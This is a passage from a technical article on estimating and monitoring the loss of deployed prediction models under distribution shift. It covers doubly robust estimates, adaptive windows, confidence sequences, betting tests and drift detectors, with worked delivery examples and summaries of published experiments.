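The function h also needs a form that can represent the expected loss. In Example A, the flat line's expected loss at input x is 1 + (x² − 1)². If h can represent this curve, its average over the new inputs is 8, the true loss. The best quadratic approximation on the old inputs is 4x² − 1, which averages 3 over the old inputs, matching the true loss there, but only 7 over the new ones. The best straight line is the constant 3, which would show no increase in loss. Like reweighting, the method assumes that the distribution of outcomes given inputs hasn't changed. It still returns an estimate for inputs unlike any in the old data, such as the island deliveries,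 but that estimate is an extrapolation.

### When a loss predictor adds information

A model that predicts probabilities already has an estimate of its own loss. If it gives an event a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 or 0, its expected squared error should be p(1 − p). The actual squared error differs from this by

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

A second model can therefore improve on p(1 − p) only if it can predict y − p, which means that the first model's probabilities are too high or too low for some identifiable group of cases. For example, if the first model predicts 0.2 for a group in which the event occurs 40 per cent of the time, p(1 − p) gives an estimated loss of 0.16, but the true expected loss is 0.28. At p = 0.5, the loss is 0.25 whether or not the event occurs, so p(1 − p) is already exact.

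Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove this connection between loss prediction and miscalibration in both directions for binary classification. They measure miscalibration by averaging (y − p)(1 − 2p) times a function of the case with values between −1 and 1. If a loss predictor reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimate by α, some such function has an average of at least α/2. Conversely, a function with an average of β yields a loss predictor that reduces the error by at least β². In experiments on credit default and bank marketing, loss predictors gained more when the first model was worse calibrated on its worst subgroup. The loss predictors gained almost nothing when the first model was a logistic regression, random forest or neural network, because these were well calibrated.

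A loss predictor can also benefit from information that the first model lacks. For example, a hospital whose model was trained only on X-rays could give the loss predictor the patients' medical histories. But the hospital could use the same histories to improve the model's predictions.

Direct loss estimation can still be useful for regression despite this result. A regression model that outputs only a mean doesn't estimate its own loss, and even if it predicts the mean perfectly, the loss predictor h can still learn where the noise is large. The theorem also covers only loss predictors evaluated on the distribution they learned from, so it gives no guarantee under drift.

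### Combining predicted losses with weights

Direct loss estimation fails if h is wrong, and weighting fails if the weights are wrong. The doubly robust estimate needs only one of them to be right. With ŵ(x) for the estimated weight, it is

average of h(x) over the new inputs + average of ŵ(x) × [loss − h(x)] over the labelled old examples

The second term uses the old outcomes to correct the errors in h. If h is right, loss − h(x) averages to zero at every input, so the correction also averages to zero, whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the correction equals, on average, the true loss minus the mean of h over the new inputs. Adding the first term then gives the true loss, whatever h is.

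In general, if L(x) is the true expected loss at x and w(x) the true weight, the bias of the estimate is the average over the old inputs of

(ŵ(x) − w(x)) × (L(x) − h(x))

This is a product of two errors, so it is zero if either is zero and small if both are small. Example A shows what happens when one or both components are wrong. Its wrong weights are those for new inputs centred on 0.5 instead of 1.

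| Loss model h | Weights | Predicted loss alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 8 | 4.06 | 8 |
| Quadratic | Correct | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Quadratic | Wrong | 7 | 4.06 | 7.06 |

The combination can also be much more precise than weighting alone, because the large weights multiply the errors of h instead of the losses. With 1,000 old examples and the correct weights, the weighted estimate had a standard error of 3.9. The doubly robust estimate, which also uses 1,000 new inputs, has a standard error of 0.9 if h is exactly right and 2.9 if h is the quadratic.

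*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) derives this estimate and proves that it converges to the true loss if either component is correctly specified. The paper also shows that the estimate allows valid confidence intervals when h and the weights come from flexible machine-learning methods, which converge slowly. In that case, the analyst should fit both components on data separate from the data used in the averages.

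The experiments cover only binary outcomes. In simulations with 1,000 observations, the unadjusted loss was 12 per cent too low. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when one component was correct and biased when both were wrong. With flexible curves for both components, its bias was about 1 per cent.

Morrison and colleagues also estimated how well a lung cancer model from a large American screening trial would predict cancer among everyone eligible for screening. For that population they had a national survey with 189 eligible people and no cancer outcomes. All three adjusted estimates of the squared error were well above the unadjusted one. Weighting gave 0.052, with a standard error of 0.0075. Using the predicted loss alone gave 0.049, with a standard error of 0.0049. The doubly robust method also gave 0.049, but its protection against a wrong loss model raised the standard error to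 0.0067.

### Outcomes observed only for selected cases

The old data may also have missing outcomes. If a hospital measures a substance in the blood only when a doctor orders the test, the patients with known results are not typical of its patients. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) extends the doubly robust estimate to this case by dividing each labelled example's weight by the probability that a case with its inputs has a known outcome. In the delivery example, long trips had a weight of 2.5. If the firm recorded the outcome of only one long trip in four, each recorded trip would have a weight of 10. The correction term is then an average over all the old cases, counting those without known outcomes as zero.

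In addition to covariate shift and bounded weights, the method needs two assumptions about the missing outcomes. First, every kind of case must have had some chance of having its outcome recorded. Second, among cases with the same inputs, whether the outcome is known must be unrelated to its value. The second assumption fails if doctors order tests for patients who look ill in ways that the inputs don't capture, and this failure can't be detected from the old data.

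Ulichney and Coston tested the method on records from American intensive care units. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its loss at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The first experiment used the patients' real inputs but simulated the outcomes and which of them were missing, so the true loss was known. The combined method had the least bias at all three hospitals. Correcting only for the change in patients overestimated the loss, and the overestimate grew as the recording of outcomes depended more on the inputs. The combined method's advantage in total error was less clear. Correcting only for the change in patients did about as well at one hospital, and correcting only for missing outcomes did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

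A second experiment used real results from four kinds of laboratory test. For two of them, the uncorrected loss was well below the combined estimate at one or more of the hospitals. No one knows the outcomes of untested patients, so this experiment can't show which estimate was closer to the truth. All the hospital outcomes were binary. The only experiment that tried the method on continuous outcomes used fully synthetic data. The method was roughly unbiased there, as was weighting for both problems without a loss model, but the method had a smaller typical error.

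### Matching averages instead of densities

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that weights the old data without recovering the full density ratio. The analyst chooses some features of the inputs, and the method finds the weights closest to equal that make the features' weighted averages in the old data match their averages in the new data. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two distributions differ. The weights are always exponential functions of the chosen features.

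In Example A, matching only the mean of x gives weights proportional to exp(x), which are correct. But if the new inputs had the old mean of 0 and twice the spread, matching the mean would leave all the weights equal. The estimated loss of the flat line would remain 3, while the true loss would be 42. For linear models, Amoukou and colleagues recommend also matching the averages of squares and products of inputs. Their general-purpose version divides each input, and the model's prediction, into ten bins and matches the share of cases in each bin.

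The method's guarantee assumes that a single model in the class could do well on both the old and the new data. The paper acknowledges that if none could, no reweighting method can be expected to work.

Most of the experiments are on classification, where the paper reports loss estimates 30 to 70 per cent more accurate than those of the best alternatives. The only regression test used a linear model of Californian house prices and compared the method with weights from a classifier. The table groups the test cases by how much the loss changed.

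| Change in loss | Error with Entropic Projection Alignment | Error with classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| −0.025 to −0.018 | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| −0.018 to 0 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 0 to 0.054 | 0.012 | 0.074 |
| 0.054 to 0.092 | 0.017 | 0.028 |

The new method detected 89 per cent of the increases in loss, and the classifier weights detected none. The classifier weights were more accurate in the second row, although the paper says its method was the most accurate in every group. The paper didn't test direct loss estimation or a doubly robust estimate, so it doesn't show whether matching averages works better than either.

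### Data faults that look like drift

Inputs can appear to change when only the way they are recorded has changed. If a firm's map service fails and its software enters a distance of zero, the data will appear to contain more short trips. Weighting will then count the old short trips more heavily and lower the estimated loss, but the true loss will rise because the model is predicting short times for long trips.

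Leest and colleagues handle such faults separately from real changes in the population. They first reproduce the fault in the old labelled data, for example by deleting the same share of distances and filling the gaps as the production software does. They then weight the old examples to match the new ones, using only inputs that the fault didn't affect, and measure the model's loss on the altered data. They repeat this with one fault left out to estimate how much repairing it would help.

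The method works only if the analyst has identified the fault and can reproduce it. It also assumes that, although the population has changed, cases with the same values of the unaffected inputs have the same distribution of other inputs and outcomes as before.

Their one regression task was to predict the duration of taxi trips on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 0.01 is roughly 1 per cent. They added simulated faults to real data and compared each method's estimate of the mean absolute error with the actual value. The table gives the average difference, multiplied by 100.

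| Simulated fault | Assume no change | Weight on all inputs | Reproduce the fault only | Reproduce the fault and weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 3.82 | 3.58 | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| Delayed updates | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| Changed calculations | 13.09 | 12.83 | 1.99 | 1.37 |

Most of the improvement came from reproducing the fault, which is unsurprising because the experimenters had specified the fault for the method. When they added four faults at once and specified only some of them, the estimates became more accurate with each additional fault specified.

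The method can miss a fall in performance, as a case study on classification shows. The model predicted which customers of a music service would cancel, and outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In the eighth of twelve weeks, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not reflect this. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, as the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues could not establish the cause.

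### Two worlds with the same inputs

No improvement in these methods can remove the need for an assumption about the outcomes. Consider two worlds with the same past, in which the mean outcome was 2x, the noise had variance 1 and the inputs followed N(0,1). The analyst has fitted f(x) = 2x. In production, the inputs still follow N(0,1) in both worlds. The slope is still 2 in the first world, so the model's loss is 1. In the second world the slope is now 3, and the loss is

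1 + E[(3x − 2x)²] = 1 + E[x²] = 2

Before new outcomes arrive, the analyst has the old examples, the new inputs and the model's predictions for those inputs. These have the same distribution in both worlds, so any method that uses only them must give the same estimate on average in both. The true loss is 1 in one world and 2 in the other, so that average is wrong by at least 0.5 in at least one of them. More inputs or a more flexible method can't lower that minimum.

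All the methods above would give an estimate of about 1. The second model predicts a loss of 1 at every input, the weights all equal 1, the doubly robust correction averages zero, the feature averages already match, and there is no data fault to reproduce. The estimate is correct in the first world and too low by 1 in the second. If the new slope were 12, the loss would be 101 and the estimate would still be 1. An analyst who assumes that the slope has changed by at most 1 can conclude that the loss is between 1 and 2, but the new inputs cannot narrow that range.

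Ulichney and Coston observed the same problem in simulations. As they made larger changes to the relationship between inputs and outcomes, every method they tested, including their own, became more biased.

### Breaking the tie with a few outcomes

A small random sample of production outcomes can distinguish the two worlds. With 50 outcomes, the average squared error has mean 1 and standard error 0.2 in the first world, and mean 2 and standard error 0.4 in the second. An analyst who chooses the second world whenever the average exceeds 1.4 is wrong about 3 per cent of the time in the first world and 5 per cent in the second. If the analyst knows that only the slope can have changed, they can instead estimate it from 20 outcomes and choose the world with the nearer slope, which is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The average squared error needs more outcomes, but it also works for other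 kinds of drift.

The sample has to be random. The first 50 outcomes to arrive may come mainly from quick deliveries, and customers who complain are likely to have had unusually late ones. Sampling helps when outcomes already exist but are expensive to collect, as when an inspector has to visit a house to value it. It can't speed up an outcome that hasn't happened yet, such as the repayment of a three-year loan.

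The analyst can combine the sample with a loss model by averaging h over all the new inputs and adding a correction, the average of loss − h(x) over the sampled cases. This is the doubly robust formula with production outcomes in place of old ones. Because the sample is random, the weights are all 1 and the estimate is unbiased even if h is wrong. In Example A, where the true loss is 8, an estimate from 100 sampled outcomes alone has a standard error of 2.2. Adding 10,000 unlabelled inputs and an accurate h reduces the standard error to 0.6. In the two worlds, h is 1 everywhere, so it doesn't improve the precision. The estimate still centres on the true loss in both worlds because the correction averages 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

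## Tracking the loss once outcomes arrive

If outcomes arrive routinely, the analyst can measure the loss in every period. The simplest estimate of the current loss, meaning the expected loss under today's P_t, is the fixed model's average loss over the last k periods. The true loss also covers the rest of the production period, so it depends on future drift.

A long window contains many outcomes, so its average is precise, but the older outcomes may come from a time when the loss was different. In Example B, the loss rises from 1.0 to 2.0 over twenty periods. The table shows how well different windows estimate the final value if 50 outcomes arrive per period.

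| Window | Expected value of the average | Standard error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last period | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last 4 periods | 1.86 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Last 10 periods | 1.62 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| All 20 periods | 1.36 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Four periods is the best window here, but an analyst could work this out only by knowing the drift in advance.

### Letting the data choose the window

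Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, give a method that chooses k from the losses themselves. It assumes that outcomes are independent and that every loss lies in a known range of width M. For each window, with n outcomes, the analyst does the following:

1. Compute the average loss and the standard deviation v of the losses.
2. Compute a noise term, v√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) + 8M ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), where δ is a small error probability. The sampling error of the average is unlikely to exceed this.
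3. Compare the average with that of every shorter window. From each difference, subtract the noise terms of both windows. The largest result, or zero if none is positive, is the window's estimated staleness.
4. Choose the window with the smallest sum of noise term and estimated staleness.

The average loss over a shorter window is more current. If it differs from the average over a longer window by more than noise can explain, the loss must have changed within the longer window.

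Suppose a firm makes 100 deliveries a week, and roadworks raised its model's expected squared error from 4 to 8 four weeks ago. To keep the example short, the firm considers only three windows. It also sets δ = 0.1 and, as Han and colleagues do in their experiments, leaves out the second part of the noise term. The noise term is then 2.45 standard errors.

| Window | Average loss | Noise term | Estimated staleness | Sum |
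|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 4 weeks | 8.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 16 weeks | 5.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The 16-week average is 3.1 below the four-week average, and the two noise terms account for only 1.7 of that. The method therefore picks four weeks and estimates the loss at 8.1. Three weeks earlier, after one week of roadworks, it would have been much less accurate. Typical averages would have been 8, 5 and 4.25, so the method would again have picked four weeks and estimated 5.

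Han and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the estimate is at most three times the smallest value, across all windows, of the noise term plus the actual staleness. Actual staleness is the largest gap between the current expected loss and the expected loss in any period of the window. If the process has been constant for the last K periods but was different before that, the estimate is nearly as good as if the analyst had known K.

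The result also shows how the best window depends on the speed of drift. Suppose the expected loss changes by at most D per period and one outcome arrives per period. Leaving out constants, a window of k periods has an error of at most kD from stale data and 1/√k from noise. The two parts are equal, at D^(1/3), when k = D^(−2/3). With D = 0.001, the window is 100 periods and each part is 0.1. With drift eight times as fast, the window shrinks to 25 periods and each part doubles to 0.2. No method can improve on the D^(1/3) rate, even if it knows D.

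*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) estimates the current value without a window, using wavelet denoising, which smooths a series at many time scales at once. The method also needs no prior knowledge of the drift.

### Experiments with adaptive windows

Han and colleagues tested how well their method chooses between models. One dataset contained 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months. For each month, they trained random forests and XGBoost models on the last 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 months (256 covered all the data so far), which gave ten candidates. They picked one using validation sales from a recent window and scored it on other sales from the current month.

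The other dataset contained 118,883 machine-learning papers from the preprint server arXiv, over 200 weeks. The task was to estimate the share of papers about deep learning. That share changed slowly, and each week had only five validation papers.

| Validation window | Dubai prices: mean squared error (log price) | Paper topics: excess loss × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.071 | 6.7 |
| 4 periods | 0.069 | 4.5 |
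| 16 periods | 0.071 | 2.4 |
| 64 periods | 0.091 | 1.7 |
| 256 periods | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| Adaptive | 0.071 | 2.4 |

Short windows did best on the apartment prices, which changed abruptly, and long windows did best on the paper topics. The adaptive method did better than the worst fixed windows on both datasets but was not the best on either. A fixed window of 16 periods would have matched it on both, though nobody could have known that beforehand. In simulations where the mean changed a lot and the noise was low, the adaptive method beat every fixed window.

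These experiments evaluate only the models the method selected, so they don't show how accurately it estimates a loss. The proof doesn't apply to these experiments either, because it requires the actual range M and a much smaller δ than they used.

### Comparing two models by their difference

Han and colleagues choose between two models by applying the same method to the difference between the models' losses on each outcome. This is usually more precise than estimating each loss separately, because hard cases tend to be hard for both models. Suppose the two models' squared errors each have a standard deviation of 6 and their correlation is 0.95. With 400 deliveries, each model's average loss has a standard error of 0.30, but the average difference has a standard error of 0.095. If the average losses are 4.0 and 4.3, their separate intervals overlap heavily, but the difference is about three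 standard errors from zero.

The difference between two models' losses can also change more slowly than the losses themselves. A month of snow that adds 3 to both losses leaves the difference unchanged, so the analyst can use a longer window to compare the models than to estimate either model's loss.

With more than two candidates, Han and colleagues run a knockout tournament, which needs one fewer comparison than there are candidates. For regression with bounded outcomes and no covariate shift, they prove a stronger guarantee. If the process has been stable over the last n outcomes, the winner's excess loss is at most on the order of the best candidate's excess loss plus 1/n. Estimating each candidate's loss separately would give 1/√n instead of 1/n.

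### Repeated checks and false alarms

An analyst may want a running estimate of the loss and an alarm when it rises too far. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the expected loss is at least the average loss over n outcomes minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, this margin falls to 0.05 after about 600 outcomes.

That guarantee holds for a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. In monitoring, each repeated check adds another chance of a false alarm. Running an ordinary two-sided test at the 5 per cent level after each of ten equal batches gives about a 19 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If the checks continue forever, a false alarm is certain. In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), the false-alarm rate of a bound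 based on the normal distribution quickly exceeded its nominal 10 per cent under continuous monitoring.

Dividing the permitted error among the checks would restore the guarantee, but it wastes data because it ignores that successive checks share most of their outcomes.

A confidence sequence solves the problem more efficiently. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over an unlimited time. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains the difference by the position of the words "for all t":

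- ordinary intervals: for all t, the probability that interval t contains the true value is at least 95 per cent;
- a confidence sequence: the probability that, for all t, interval t contains the true value is at least 95 per cent.

An analyst with a confidence sequence can check after every outcome and stop whenever the result looks conclusive, but the margin is somewhat wider than the ordinary one. For losses between 0 and 1, one standard sequence needs about 770 outcomes to reach a lower margin of 0.05, compared with 600 for the ordinary method, if the analyst tunes it for that sample size. At much smaller or larger sizes, its margin is even wider relative to the ordinary one.

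### A test for a harmful rise in loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether the loss has risen by more than the user can tolerate. Their test works as follows:

1. Use the held-out sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the old expected loss.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest rise that would not justify any action.
3. After each new outcome, compute a lower bound on the average expected loss since deployment, using a confidence sequence.
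4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The average in step 3 is the true loss over the production period so far. If each bound has an error probability of 5 per cent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10 per cent, however the process drifts within the tolerance.

The test requires a bounded loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that squared error is bounded only if the outcomes are, a reasonable assumption for rainfall but perhaps not for financial losses. A cap of 100 on the delivery firm's squared errors would make the margin too wide to be useful, as it did for the held-out loss. The firm can instead monitor the share of deliveries for which the model's prediction is off by more than 4 minutes, so that each loss is 0 or 1.

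If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, this share is 4.6 per cent. With 2,500 held-out deliveries, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.0 per cent, and a tolerance of 3 points puts the alarm threshold at 10 per cent. Roadworks that add 2 minutes to every trip raise the share to 16 per cent. The lower bound then reaches the threshold once its margin shrinks to 6 points, which takes about 540 deliveries with a tuned confidence sequence. If the share rises only to 11 per cent, the margin has to shrink to 1 point, which takes about 19,000 deliveries. A share of 9 per cent is more than the firm meant to tolerate, but an alarm is unlikely at any sample size because the share is below the threshold.

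Bounds that use the observed variance are tighter than those based only on the range, and they detected harmful shifts much sooner in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a related detector and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

In experiments on handwritten digits, the test distinguished harmful changes from harmless ones in cases a person might misjudge. Of the distortions tested, only moving the digits within the image consistently harmed the classifier, even though it looks fairly harmless. In another experiment, which added three levels of fog to photographs, only the heaviest level consistently mattered.

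### Rises that come late

An average of all losses since deployment responds slowly to late changes. If the firm's share of large errors stays at 4.6 per cent for 5,000 deliveries and then jumps to 16 per cent, another 1,800 deliveries pass before the average exceeds the tolerated 7.6 per cent, even without an allowance for noise.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the expected loss has exceeded a limit ε at any time. The test is like a series of bets that the loss is above the limit. It starts with a stake of 1 and, after each loss z, multiplies the stake by

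1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ is the size of the bet and may depend only on earlier losses. As long as the expected loss is at most ε, no betting strategy makes the stake grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so the analyst raises an alarm when it does.

With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2/3, each large error multiplies the stake by 1.6, and each other delivery multiplies it by 0.933. If large errors occur 10 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If they occur 16 per cent of the time, the stake typically grows by about 1.7 per cent per delivery and reaches 10, the threshold for δ = 0.1, after about 130 deliveries. But after 100 deliveries at the old rate of 4.6 per cent, the stake would typically have fallen to about 0.01, and detecting a jump to 16 per cent would then take about 390 more deliveries.

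Timans and colleagues reduce this delay by setting λ from the recent average loss and betting nothing while that average is below the limit. They compute the average over a sliding window so that old successes don't keep it low. With a shorter window, the monitor reacts faster but is also more sensitive to a few misleading outcomes.

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume independent outcomes, whereas the betting test allows dependence. But the betting test has a stricter condition for safety, because the expected loss given everything that has happened so far must be below the limit at every step. A snowy week with predictably large errors can therefore justify an alarm even if the average loss over the whole winter is acceptable.

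In simulations with a growing share of unusual cases, an alarm based on the plain running average went off falsely too often. Of the methods that kept false alarms under control, the betting test followed the actual loss most closely, although it was slower than the plain average. One regression example used about 12,000 measurements from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. A random forest trained on the healthy state predicted the amount of wear, with an interval of fixed width around each prediction. As the wear increased, the test eventually rejected nearly all the candidate interval widths, from which an engineer would conclude that the model needed replacing.

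### Alarms for any change

Other monitors look for any kind of change. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced one of these, ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*. ADWIN adds each new loss to a window, keeps a moving average over that window, and looks for a point that splits the window into two parts with clearly different averages. If it finds one, it signals drift and discards the older part. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* (2023) points out that ADWIN accepts any real-valued input, so it can track squared errors as well as error rates.

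ADWIN sets no minimum size for a change, so with enough outcomes it responds to even a tiny rise or fall in the average loss. Its guarantee against false alarms applies to each step separately, so an error probability of 0.002 per step allows up to two false alarms, on average, in 1,000 steps. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, the 10 per cent limit on the probability of a false alarm covers the whole run.

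Monitors that look only at inputs can respond to harmless drift and miss harmful drift, as the tests in *When to Trust a PFN* showed. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, took a model that predicts incomes in California and applied it elsewhere. The average inputs moved by similar amounts in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota, but the error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 per cent in Washington and rose to 27.8 in South Dakota. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier deteriorated while checks on its 22 inputs gave only sporadic alerts. These alerts were unrelated to the size of the drift and also occurred before it began.

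Conformal martingales test for drift by betting on the size of the model's errors. For each new case, the analyst computes a p-value, which is the share of cases so far, including the new one, whose errors are at least as large as the new one's (with ties broken at random). If past and new cases are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The analyst bets that they aren't, and a large gain is evidence of drift. But the drift may be harmless. If customers start ordering more short trips, for example, small errors become more common, and an ordinary martingale eventually raises an alarm even though the loss has fallen.

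*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms by giving past errors importance weights. A monitor on the inputs detects when they start to change, and a classifier then estimates the weights from the old and new inputs. If only the inputs have changed and the weights are right, the weighted p-values are again spread evenly. An alarm then suggests either concept drift or inputs so different that the weights fail. The input monitor helps distinguish the two, because it should detect nothing if only the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed.

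In one experiment on medical spending, covariate shift began after 500 of 3,000 test cases. Prediction intervals still covered at least the intended 90 per cent of outcomes, yet the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. The weighted martingale did not, and the weighted intervals became narrower. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory, which had left out the assumption that future cases may depend on the values of past cases but not on their order. They report that the correction doesn't affect the experiments.

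On three regression datasets, they also measured how many outcomes passed between the start of harmful concept drift and an alarm. "Any time" methods limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm to 1 per cent. "Scheduled" methods allow, on average, at most one false alarm per 20,000 outcomes.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale, any time | Podkopaev and Ramdas, any time | Weighted martingale, scheduled | Podkopaev and Ramdas, scheduled |
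|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times as fast under the stricter guarantee, but its advantage was small or absent on two of the three datasets under the looser one. The tests also detect different changes. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracked how often outcomes fell outside the prediction intervals, but not how far outside, and its alarm is evidence that this happens more often than before. A martingale alarm shows only that the errors have changed in a way the weights can't account for.

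This difference can be serious for a regression model's loss. In the earlier delivery example, a change from 20 to 50 per cent long trips raised the loss from 4 to 7. Correct weights fully account for this change, so the weighted martingale treats it as benign. Wider prediction intervals would still cover the outcomes, but the predictions themselves would be worse on average. The table shows how each monitor should respond to three changes, given plenty of outcomes, correct weights and a tolerance of 1.

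| Change | Loss | Monitor on inputs | ADWIN on losses | Weighted martingale | Test for a harmful rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long trips fall from 20 to 10 per cent | 4 → 3 | alarm | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Long trips rise from 20 to 50 per cent | 4 → 7 | alarm | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Roadworks add 2 minutes to every trip | 4 → 8 | no alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |

An alarm is more useful if it also helps identify the repair needed. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, monitors models that predict which American homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, early repayments rise across all loans, and adjusting the overall level of the predictions may be enough. If the model's scores become less closely linked to repayment, the model should be reviewed. Xu distinguishes these two cases by taking the number of early repayments each month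 as given and testing only which loans were repaid.

On data from January 2016 to August 2025, the level monitor first raised an alarm in January 2018, for both a model retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The main test for a weak link raised no alarm for either model. A more sensitive rule signalled a weakening of the frozen model in April 2018, but its guarantee allows one false alarm every 20 months on average. Simulations with a constant link reproduced 70 per cent of the variance in the retrained model's monthly ranking accuracy over this period, so much of that movement can be explained without a change in the link.

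### Few outcomes and late outcomes

If outcomes are expensive to collect, the analyst can combine a few of them with predicted ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's test in this way. A second model predicts outcomes for the unlabelled cases, and the analyst uses the known outcomes to correct its average error, as in the earlier combination of a loss model with a random sample. The guarantee against false alarms therefore holds even if the second model predicts poorly.

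In an image experiment with one known outcome and 15 unlabelled cases per step, the average loss passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the original test at about step 800. A method that uses no outcomes, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), raised no alarm during the experiment. With a language model that answered questions, the new method cut the delay from about 250 steps to 220. The improvement was larger when a better model supplied the missing outcomes. All these tasks were classification, and the permitted false-alarm rate was a generous 25 per cent.

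Checking only a sample of cases also causes a delay of its own. If an inspector checks one case in 100, a change just after a check goes unseen for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that no rule based only on past outcomes can avoid this. If a monitor checks a share b of cases while all is well, its worst-case delay is approximately at least

(ln A)/h + 1/b

where 1/A limits the false-alarm rate per case and h measures how much evidence each outcome provides after the change. For an error rate that jumps to 30 per cent when the limit is 10 per cent, h is 0.154. With A = 1,000 and b = 0.01, gathering the evidence takes about 45 cases, even if the monitor checks every case once it becomes suspicious. Waiting for the next check adds up to 100.

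A change in the inputs can prompt the monitor to start checking sooner. Cao shows that this can remove the wait when the harmful change also affects the inputs. The alarm still depends only on outcomes, so a harmless change in the inputs doesn't make false alarms more likely. However, in Cao's experiments, the monitor requested almost every outcome after such a change.

When outcomes arrive late, as in the earlier version of Example B with a delay of ten periods, no choice of window can make them current. If the loss changes by at most D per period, a delay of d periods adds at most dD to the error. This extra error doesn't depend on k, so the best window length under the earlier formula stays the same. Han and colleagues' experiments had no delay, because validation outcomes from the current month or week were available.

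Podkopaev and Ramdas's test also works when outcomes arrive in delayed batches. The delay doesn't weaken the test's guarantee against false alarms, but it postpones a real alarm by at least the length of the delay. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* compared immediate outcomes with delays of a week, a month and a year, using an alarm that went off when precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell by more than 5 per cent. With immediate outcomes, the alarm went off shortly after the classifier began to deteriorate. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for the mental-health outcomes in the simulation, it never went off before the simulation ended.

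## What can be guaranteed about future loss

Monitoring detects a rise in loss only after it has begun. To guarantee anything about future loss, an analyst must assume something about how the production period relates to past data. Without such an assumption, no amount of past data can rule out that every delivery next month will take an hour longer than the model predicts.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

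In the earlier example of two worlds with the same inputs, concept drift had changed the slope in one of them. Even ruling out concept drift is not enough for a guarantee about future loss. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves this for a learner who has old examples with outcomes and new inputs without them, and who must choose a classifier for the new cases. In the paper's examples, the classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 below some point and 0 above it.

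In one example, the old inputs are the odd-numbered points of a fine grid, all with outcome 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points. Any stretch of the grid contains nearly the same share of the old inputs as of the new ones, so a threshold on the input barely distinguishes the two distributions. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no input occurs in both periods. But the new outcomes could be all 0 or all 1, and the learner's data would be the same in both cases. Any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100 per cent, so its error rate is at least 50 per cent in one of them, however many examples the learner has.

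Requiring some overlap between the old and new inputs hardly helps. If the even-numbered points had a tiny probability in the old data, the importance weights would exist, but a sample of realistic size would contain almost no even-numbered points to weight.

The example requires outcomes that can jump between neighbouring points. An analyst can rule it out by making the further assumption that the mean outcome varies smoothly with the input. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for kernel ridge regression relies on a similar assumption, together with a limit on the weights.

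The covariate shift assumption is also insufficient when a single classifier has low error in both periods but the inputs may differ greatly. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a good common classifier are together sufficient. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is redundant when both of these conditions hold and can't replace either one.

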